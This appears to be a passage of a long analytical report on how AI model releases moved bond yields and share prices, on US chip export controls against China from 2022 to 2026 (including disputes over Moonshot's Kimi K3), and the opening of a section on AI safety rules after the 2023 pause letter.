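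A second test allowed for the possibility that laboratories time their releases in response to each other. It kept the release dates fixed and shifted the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The corresponding figures were 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one, so the evidence is fairly good for the former and weak for the latter.

Many of the releases are also close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so the same fall in yields can be counted for several models. A regression divides the change among overlapping releases, but it assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

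### How forecasters sorted the releases

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, to separate the releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them. One Metaculus question asks when a single AI system will first pass a demanding conversation test, control a robot and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They counted a release as good news about the pace of AI if the median forecast date moved earlier in the 15 trading days either side of it, and as bad news if the date moved later. There were 17 good-news releases and 13 bad-news ones.

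Yields fell clearly around the 17 events. Random dates showed a fall as large less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Around the 13 events, the changes were small enough to be chance. The size of the revision also mattered in the shorter window, where the rank correlation between forecast changes and changes in 20-year Treasury yields was 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). In the longer window it was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

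The main result held up in most of the checks. Dropping any one, two or three releases did not change the direction of the good-news result, though dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant. The result also held at long maturities when the random dates came only from days with other market-moving events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

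Bad news did not raise yields, though it ought to if good news lowers them. The "bad" releases may have been less good news than the others. Another Metaculus question asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and the average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 bad-news releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. But that forecast had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly rise further, so the evidence for this explanation comes almost entirely from the first few releases.

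### Why a fall in yields is puzzling

In the standard theory of interest rates, people lend less when they expect to be richer later, because extra money will then be worth less to them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give a version that also allows for uncertainty. In slightly different notation, it is

r = d + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate. The discount rate d measures how much less people value the future than the present, including the yearly chance that they will die before spending their savings. Expected consumption growth is g, and σ is the uncertainty about that growth, measured as a standard deviation. Finally, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

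Suppose d is 1%, γ is 2, g is 1.5% and σ is 2%. The real interest rate is then 1% + 3% − 0.08%, or about 3.9%. If people come to expect growth of 2.5%, the rate rises by two percentage points. If they come to believe that AI has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, d rises by one point and so does the rate. Only the last term lowers the rate. If σ rises to 10%, people save more as a precaution and the rate falls from 3.9% to 2%.

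If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real interest rate would be 31% with γ at 1 and d at 1%, far above anything in modern experience. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In the online post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that investors either expected transformative AI to be a long way off or were badly underestimating it.

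By this theory, news of faster AI progress should raise yields, whether investors expect riches or extinction. In the formula, only greater uncertainty could explain a fall, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of it. Uncertainty about a lasting growth rate builds up over time, so it should lower interest rates more for distant years than for near ones. But they found that beyond ten years, inflation-protected forward rates (the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for future periods) fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, however distant the period.

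If uncertainty didn't change, the fall must come from g or d. With γ at 2, a drop of 0.049 points in expected annual growth lowers the interest rate by 2 × 0.049 = 0.098 points. Alternatively, investors may have lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Such an outcome could be human extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs the money a bond pays.

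Extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. They would make ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries equally worthless, so a change in the probability of such outcomes should not affect the price of one relative to the other. But the price of long-maturity ordinary Treasuries rose relative to that of inflation-protected ones around the releases, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

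Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to 1.47 percentage points a year, which is most of a rich economy's growth per person. Investors would have had to lower their expectations that much in the same years that they pushed Nvidia's shares to record prices. Andrews and Farboodi call the figures surprisingly large and some of their model's assumptions implausible, and they treat the calculation as one interpretation among several.

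### Unequal gains, extra savings and safer debt

The formula treats everyone as one average person. If the gains from AI go mostly to people who own shares, those who buy government bonds could expect to become poorer even as the economy grows faster. They would save more, and yields would fall. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), predicts the opposite. In that model, a household's share of the income from AI depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise in advance. Because reasonable models predict opposite movements, a fall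 in yields alone doesn't show what investors expect.

A second explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi take from the economist Ricardo Caballero, is that rich households save a larger share of any extra wealth. An AI boom makes them richer, and some of their new savings go into safe bonds, which lowers yields. Low interest rates then help support high share prices and more investment in AI. In this account, most people can still expect to be better off. Belief in fast progress would also make that progress cheaper to finance, the same kind of self-fulfilment that Boine described at OpenAI.

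The third explanation concerns the American government's finances. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron start from official budget estimates. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly over the next decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending, mainly pensions and health care, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving far more money to repay lenders. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though a note to the article gives 101.

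This explanation needs much smaller changes in belief. The article uses figures from an earlier version of the bond study, in which ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. If yields respond in proportion, each release had to add only about 0.013 points to expected productivity growth. The explanation also requires Congress to keep the extra revenue, whereas it handed back the surpluses of the late 1990s in tax cuts.

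Andrews and Farboodi found some evidence against the idea that government yields fell because the government had become a safer borrower. The price of insurance against an American government default hardly changed around the releases. Company bond yields also fell around good-news releases, and the gap between company and government yields did not widen, though it might have if only the government had become safer. Neither test is decisive, since good news about AI could also make companies safer.

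Whichever explanation is right, a yield 0.1 percentage points lower would save the government about $32 billion a year once it had refinanced all of the debt, which The Two Cents values at about $32 trillion.

### Open-weight models and the opposite result

The 30 releases were all of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight, including models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points, while after an open-weight release they had risen by 11 to 15. Across all 47 releases, the average change was about zero.

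The rise in yields after open-weight releases is the less certain part of this result. In several checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend, but the gap between the two kinds of release usually remained. The wide window makes sense because investors took a week to react to DeepSeek R1, but it also includes a lot of other news.

Björkegren found that yields did not differ consistently with a model's test scores, its distance from the frontier, its country of origin or the direction in which Metaculus forecasts moved. The last result is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that falls in yields clustered around good news. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was statistically weaker. The two studies use different samples and slightly different methods,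 and neither has enough releases to settle the disagreement.

If Björkegren is right, the pace of AI progress is probably not what moves bond yields, because open and closed models rely on much the same technology. Who will profit from AI may matter more. Closed models concentrate the gains in a few companies, while any company can build on open ones. Under the unequal-gains explanation, bond buyers would expect to be poorer after a closed release and better off after an open one, so yields should move in opposite directions. Open models might also lead more companies to borrow to invest, which would push yields up. The difference between open and closed releases is harder to explain by safer government debt, since an open-weight model can also raise productivity and tax revenue.

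### Shares of the companies most exposed to AI

Around the same 30 releases, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 index or in Nvidia's shares. In theory, share prices could move either way. In the valuation formula V = C/(r − g), faster economic growth can raise both a company's own growth rate, g, and the return investors require, r. If r rises by two percentage points and g by one, the company is worth less.

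An index can also stay flat while money moves between the companies in it. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked for such movement using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, that cover 380 trillion tokens of use between January 2024 and April 2026. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure of AI use, then sorted companies into five groups by how closely their share prices had followed that measure over the previous 13 weeks.

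Across 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by 1.7% from the release day to five trading days later. Adjusting for company size and other characteristics known to affect returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, with weaker statistical support. The response was smaller for 36 releases from other developers.

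In this study, an exposed company is one whose shares had recently risen in weeks when AI use grew quickly. Such companies are not necessarily in technology. Retail was the most exposed industry, the average for high-technology companies was close to zero, and some chip and software companies were among the least exposed. In the S&P 500, AppLovin, which sells advertising software, had the highest exposure, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. Because new models attract use, the sorting may partly pick out companies whose shares had done well around earlier releases.

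Releases also explain only part of the gap. The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 0.6% a week over the whole sample, and by 0.34% in weeks without a major release. A lead of 0.6% a week compounds to about 37% a year, which can't last long, and Borri and colleagues say their figures describe an early and fast-moving period. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are disproportionately developers.

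### The software sell-off of early 2026

In the first two months of 2026, news of faster AI progress lowered the share prices of many companies. In January Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and at the end of the month added plug-ins for particular jobs, including legal work such as reviewing contracts. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell by about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell by nearly 20%. On 20 February Anthropic announced a tool that searches computer code for security flaws, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell.

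Two days later, on a Sunday, Citrini Research, which sells market analysis to subscribers, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The article, by Citrini's founder James van Geelen and the investor Alap Shah, is written as a report from June 2028 looking back on an economic collapse. Van Geelen and Shah said it was a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI has become good enough to replace many office workers, so companies cut staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts other companies, which then make more cuts. AI agents also shop around for their users, which wipes out the fees of businesses that profit from customers' inertia. By the end, unemployment is above 10% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

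On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell by about 1%, and shares in software, payment and delivery companies fell further. The same day, Anthropic published an article on using its coding agent to modernise programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks and governments still depend on. IBM makes much of its money from the large computers that run those programs. Its shares fell by about 13%, their steepest daily drop since 2000, according to Reuters. Over the weekend, President Trump had announced a new global tariff of 15% after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones, so AI may not have been the only reason shares fell.

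Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, ran an event study on 31 companies. Eight were "legacy-service vendors", such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, which earn money by maintaining or replacing old computer systems. Sixteen were banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems, and seven were large software and cloud companies used as the benchmark. From the day before 24 February to the day after, the vendors' average abnormal return was −6.39%.

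Measured from 24 February, the vendors lost only 0.92%, so about 5.5 points of that fall came on the Monday, the day before. IBM's fall alone would account for about 1.6 points of an eight-company average. The benchmark also makes the number hard to interpret, because several of its seven companies, including Salesforce and Adobe, sell the kind of software that investors feared AI would replace. If their shares were falling too, the vendors lost more than 6.39% in absolute terms, and the figure measures only how much worse they did than other threatened companies.

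### Whether products or stories moved the prices

The products in the news explain quite well which companies fell. Legal publishers fell after the release of a legal plug-in, security companies after a security tool, and IBM after an article about COBOL. In Gong's study, the vendors, which could lose revenue if modernisation became cheaper, fell more than twice as much as the companies that buy their services. In the valuation formula, with a required return of 10% and expected growth of 6%, a loss of 6.4% corresponds to a permanent cut in growth of less than 0.3 percentage points, so a fall of that size need not mean that investors panicked.

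Products explain the timing less well. Anthropic had held a public webinar on modernising old financial systems with its coding agent in August 2025, and another on using the agent in service businesses on 27 January 2026. The vendors' shares fell 2.2% at the time of the January webinar. An investor who followed the subject already knew most of what the COBOL article contained. Far more people were paying attention on 23 February, as in the week when DeepSeek's app topped Apple's app chart.

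Gong also scored each company by how often its official filings used terms such as "COBOL", "mainframe" and "technical debt". If investors had been judging which companies would lose from AI that rewrites old code, the shares of high-scoring companies should have fallen more. The score explained almost nothing once the regression controlled for whether a company was a vendor. Investors seem to have sold vendors' shares without checking how much of each company's business was at risk, though a test of 31 companies could easily miss a real effect.

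The banks, insurers and payment companies fell too, by 2.61% relative to the benchmark. The COBOL article gave investors no obvious reason to sell them, since cheaper modernisation should save them money. Citrini's scenario did give a reason, because in it unemployed professionals stop repaying their loans and AI agents avoid card fees. This is the best sign in the data that the scenario itself moved prices. But banks are also sensitive to tariffs and interest rates, and the group fell another 3.06% around 5 March, when Anthropic published a study of AI's effects on jobs. Gong suggests that investors had begun to worry about the cost of reorganising. Two falls in a group of sixteen companies are not much evidence for that, and Gong calls the whole analysis exploratory.

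Investors could try a plug-in within an hour and check the claim that AI now does some legal work, but they could not check how many customers would cancel their subscriptions because of it, or whether a scenario set in 2028 would come true. On 24 February many software shares recovered when Anthropic presented more tools for office work together with software companies that had become its partners. The technology was no less capable than the day before, but Anthropic had now described some of the threatened companies as sellers of AI.

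## US chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It has tightened the rules several times and dropped a worldwide version of them. It also banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China, then agreed to allow sales of another more than six times as powerful. Officials defended most of these changes as a way to keep the American lead in AI. They seldom said how fast AI was improving, although the case for the controls depends heavily on that.

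### Sullivan's speech and the first rules

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had been content to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals in key technologies, but that for advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

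Sullivan's claim was about who was ahead. He described a competitor determined to overtake the United States, but he gave no date for any breakthrough, and he listed AI with microelectronics and quantum computing among the technologies that mattered. ChatGPT came out more than two months later. The policy had already begun before the speech, since in late August the government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

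The full rules followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted exports to China of fast chips and the machines that make advanced chips. It also restricted Americans' work in advanced Chinese chip factories. Its stated reasons were mostly military, such as China's use of supercomputers to design weapons.

A chip fell under the 2022 rules only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the H100's calculating speed, slowed its links to other chips and sold it in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the test for link speed. Nvidia then designed a much slower chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

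### Why the arrival date matters

If AI that outperforms human experts is two or three years away and will speed up the development of its successors, a country that gets it a year early could pull further ahead every month. China could not replace Nvidia's chips in that time, so withholding them might give the United States the one-year lead. The lost sales, and China's eventual success with its own chips, would matter only after the contest was over.

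Amodei made this case in an essay published a week after R1's release. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that if China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such AI, and could perhaps turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

If such AI is 15 years away, the same policy looks much worse. China would have time to build a chip industry, and its companies would have the customers Nvidia gave up. Nvidia would have less money for research. Chinese developers would write software for Huawei's chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and other countries might follow them. Someone who expects slow progress has good reason to keep Chinese customers buying American chips.

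A shortage of chips can be turned into a rough delay. If training costs keep falling about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a country with 1/m of its rival's computing power and equally good methods should reach each level of ability later by

delay in years = log m / log 4

A tenfold shortage means a delay of about 20 months, and a twofold shortage means six months. The calculation ignores copying, which would shorten both delays. How much a 20-month lead matters depends on what the leader can do in that time, and people with short and long forecasts disagree about that.

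Controls also work slowly, which is a problem for people who expect powerful AI soon. Chips sold before a ban keep running for years, so a ban imposed a year before powerful AI arrives has little effect. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage also has a motive to act rashly. Sullivan, by then out of office, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he thought intensive diplomacy could keep the rivalry manageable even as very powerful AI arrived.

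### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the AI diffusion rule of 15 January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 close allies, the third contained Macau and 23 countries under American arms embargoes, and the second contained every other country. In the second tier, large approved companies, mainly the American hyperscalers, could import chips more easily than anyone else. The rule also restricted companies from outside the first tier from training models that took more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and both thresholds assume that models trained with more computing power are more capable.

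This rule came closer than the other controls to relying on a claim about the pace of AI progress. Officials who briefed reporters put the American lead over China at 6 to 18 months and wanted to act before it shrank. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said in a March 2025 interview that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years, probably during Donald Trump's second term. A lead that short hardly justifies a worldwide licensing system unless the next few years are unusually important.

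Critics doubted that countries in the second tier would accept that status. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, predicted that they would slowly drift away from American technology. It also pointed out that the rule gave them a reason to favour open models, because it controlled private model weights but exempted published ones.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration withdrew it two days before that. According to the announcement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Officials had a different idea of how to keep the American lead, which was to sell American technology to friendly countries. They did not argue that the lead was safer than their predecessors had thought, or that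 AI was moving more slowly.

The legal status of the withdrawal was also unclear. The bureau announced it in a press release and promised a formal regulation later. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, the bureau had still not formally rescinded the diffusion rule by mid-2026 but was not enforcing it. The bureau drafted a replacement, then dropped it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, relying on press leaks from March 2026, say the draft would have tied licences to the amount of computing power a buyer wanted, with the lightest treatment for orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

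### From banning the H20 to selling the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion loss on inventory and orders. The official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but DeepSeek's R1 probably also contributed to the decision. The H20 calculates slowly but moves data in and out of its memory quickly, which suits it to running reasoning models like R1. After R1's release in January, members of Congress had pressed for a ban on selling the chip to China.

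Three months later the government reversed itself. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He also said the decision was part of a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, gave the clearest statement about pace. In June 2025 he put Chinese models perhaps three to six months behind and warned that strict rules could hand the world market to China. On 9 August, two days after GPT-5 came out, he wrote that predictions of a "rapid take-off" had been wrong and that the leading models were bunching together. If no developer is going to pull away, a temporary lead isn't decisive and the case for selling chips is stronger. But Sacks wrote this weeks after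 the H20 decision, so it can only have supported a policy the government had already chosen.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200. He noted that American customers were already moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and would soon have the next generation, Rubin. The bureau issued the rule allowing these sales in January 2026. It scored chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Chips that scored below 21,000 became eligible for a licence if their memory was below a set speed.

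| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | barred in 2022, eligible for a licence from January 2026 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | allowed until late 2023, eligible again from January 2026 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | allowed until April 2025, licensed again from August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | eligible for a licence from January 2026 |
| Blackwell models | above 21,000 | barred |

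The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions that the bureau wrote should stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, which is what the government now meant by a lead. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and may not delay any American order. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory has to test the chips in the United States. The testing requirement also helps the government take a quarter of the proceeds, as Trump wanted, because chips entering the country for testing would presumably be subject to a new 25% import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

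The rule was close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. The United States would stay a generation or two ahead, have more chips, and sell China what was left. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), similarly interpreted the rule as a new strategy for keeping superiority in computing while letting American companies gain Chinese customers.

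The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule might permit up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. If Chinese companies had only domestic chips to begin with, the permitted chips would multiply their new supply by five and, by the formula above, cut their delay by up to 14 months. The actual reduction would be smaller because they already had other chips, obtained both legally and illegally.

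By 31 May 2026 the US government had issued licences and cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to investingLive (2026). Chinese regulators had not approved the sales, and Beijing was still directing support to domestic chip makers. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train models in the short term without changing China's drive for self-sufficiency. That would be bad for the United States on either forecast. If AI is advancing quickly, China would get chips during the years that matter, and if it is advancing slowly, China would still not come to depend on American technology.

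### The May 2026 memo and the charges against Moonshot

Since November 2023 American companies had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters in China, even if the firm's data centre was elsewhere. The diffusion rule made this requirement part of its worldwide system. When the government stopped enforcing that system, some exporters concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country like Malaysia could now buy chips without a licence. Quartz (2026) reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were among those at issue.

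On Sunday 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the licence requirement had never lapsed. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not name Blackwell or mention the pace of AI, and it lets data centres keep using the chips they have until further notice. The government was closing a gap it had opened by hastily withdrawing the diffusion rule.

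Seven weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused the company of copying from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model, by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He also said, as Chiacu reported for Reuters, that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The month before, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable on security grounds.

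Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for querying American models that switched between methods of access to avoid detection (Quartz, 2026). He published no evidence for any of these claims. Moonshot did not immediately respond and has not disclosed which chips it used for training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied from his company's systems.

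In Kratsios's charge about chips, "acquired" and "accessed" have different legal consequences. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers without a licence, the seller broke the rules that the May memo restated. If it only rented time on servers in Thailand, it probably broke no export rule, because in July 2026 the controls covered shipments of chips but not their remote use. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, had introduced a bill to close that gap in 2025.

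### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the bureau extended the controls to remote access. Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large amounts of restricted computing abroad, and data centres that serve them must identify the users. Sales of the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials see a high risk of diversion to China there.

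The bureau's announcement called the hardware "super intelligence" chips. This appears to be a change of vocabulary rather than a claim that AI is speeding up, since the bureau's website now prints "SI" for "AI" even in announcements from 2025. The bureau justified the measure by saying that cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips remotely, which is true at any pace of AI progress.

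A scandal explains the rule's timing better than K3 does. The week before the announcement, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who formerly led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this had never happened before in their experience, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

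Diplomacy may also have mattered. Trump left for Asia that day to meet President Xi Jinping, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that he often announces action against China's technology before such meetings. But K3 had already laid the groundwork for the rule. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the bureau had opened a formal investigation in July into how companies like Moonshot were getting American chips. A rule on remote access would probably have come eventually, since Lawler's bill had passed the House, but the scandal seems to have determined its timing.

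### What R1 and K3 prove about the controls

Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that after K3 Huang argued the United States should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it. Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars if he won the argument, and his reasons were not always consistent. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang claimed both that selling chips would make no difference to China's computing power and that it would decide whether China stayed on CUDA.

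A better version of this view is that scarcity gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to economise on computing, which led to V3 and R1. Nearly four years after the first rules, Moonshot's K3 came close to the best American models, even though the company had comparatively limited computing resources, as Yu (2026) noted in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. The controls also have a drawback even if they slow China down. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argues that they have spread from a few critical technologies to large parts of the chip industry.

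Amodei answered the point about R1 in his January 2025 essay. He thought DeepSeek had some chips that were legal when it bought them, some that were still legal but should not have been, and some that were probably smuggled. R1 therefore showed that the early rules were too loose. Even so, they seem to have held DeepSeek back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

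Amodei's argument about R1 is stronger than his critics'. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the 2022 rules allowed, so R1 cannot show what happens when China can't get good chips. Moonshot's K3 is a harder case for him, because by July 2026 the rules had barred H800 exports to China for almost three years. Defenders of the controls can reply that Moonshot ran short of capacity within days of the launch. They can also cite the White House's accusations that Moonshot went to Thailand for chips and to Anthropic for training data. If those are true, Moonshot lacked something at home that it badly needed.

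Supporters and critics of the controls can each explain almost any result. Supporters take a weak Chinese model as evidence that the controls are working, and say that the company behind a strong one must have smuggled chips or copied other models. Critics explain a weak model by saying China has not caught up yet, and a strong one by saying scarcity has made its engineers ingenious. The charges against Moonshot were useful to officials because they turned an embarrassing model into an argument for stricter enforcement.

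### Banning Chinese models, and Beijing's own plans

K3 also revived talk of banning Chinese models in the United States. The White House tried to distinguish open innovation from theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, but that large-scale, covert copying is unacceptable. Bessent said the options included sanctions and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Schwartz reported that talks about adding Moonshot to the list were preliminary.

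Moonshot made K3's weights public on 27 July, which limits what a ban could do. Listing the company could cut it off from American suppliers, and a separate law could stop American businesses from using the model, but the government can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Alibaba and a Huawei-based computing platform had already adapted their own chips to run it.

In late July, the British and American government institutes that test AI found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. This fits a claim in a State Department cable from April that models made by covert distillation match the originals on selected tests but not in full. But the finding is weak evidence of copying, because a company that had less computing power or did not train its model for hacking might get the same result.

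*China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that China was considering tighter controls on exports of AI and chip technology, and limits on foreign purchases of its advanced start-ups. Like Sullivan in 2022, Chinese officials seemed to think they had technology worth protecting, now that the gap had narrowed. If the controls covered model weights, they might also end the open releases that had made R1 and K3 so influential, and do more than an American ban to keep Chinese models out of the United States.

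### Evidence that could settle the argument

Moonshot could settle part of the dispute by publishing the type of chip and the number of chip-hours used to train K3, as DeepSeek did for V3. If K3 needed few chips and no copying, restricting chips cannot do much to keep China behind. If it needed a large cluster of GB300s, computing power still matters and enforcement failed. Anthropic's records of who queried Fable, and how often, could show whether copying took place on the scale Kratsios described.

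AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays an estimate by SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If that is right, enforcement has been poor, and nobody has yet seen how Chinese companies would do under controls that worked. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would be 750,000 to a million chips, close to the number the Institute for Progress thought the H200 rule might allow legally.

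The November rule may be a better test. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. By SemiAnalysis's count, the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. If a lack of computing power is what holds Chinese companies back, their models should fall further behind American ones over the year after the deadline, unless smuggled and domestic chips fill the gap. SemiAnalysis expects some companies to move their training to data centres inside China and to serve foreign customers from abroad.

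The argument for selling chips to China depends on whether Chinese companies would stay with Nvidia when free to choose. So far they have not been free, because Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and held up the H200 in 2026. China's official drive for self-sufficiency in chips also began years before the first American controls. Beijing seems to want independence from American chips whether or not Washington sells them, which weakens the hope of keeping China dependent even if AI advances slowly.

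## Safety rules from the 2023 pause letter to the June 2026 model ban

Unlike export controls, which mainly restrict foreign buyers, safety rules impose costs on a country's own companies, which can lobby against them. In 2023, lawmakers who wanted safety rules often argued that AI was improving too fast to go unregulated. By 2025 many governments had lost their enthusiasm for such rules, but few gave a slowdown in AI as the reason.

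### The alarm of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the best-known call to slow down. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signatories wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, government tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI.

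The letter had more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March (Kahn 2023) and 27,565 by 5 May. Not all of them thought AI was on the verge of a breakthrough. Gary Marcus signed a year after writing that deep learning was "hitting a wall". No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who also signed, launched xAI, a rival to OpenAI, in 2023.

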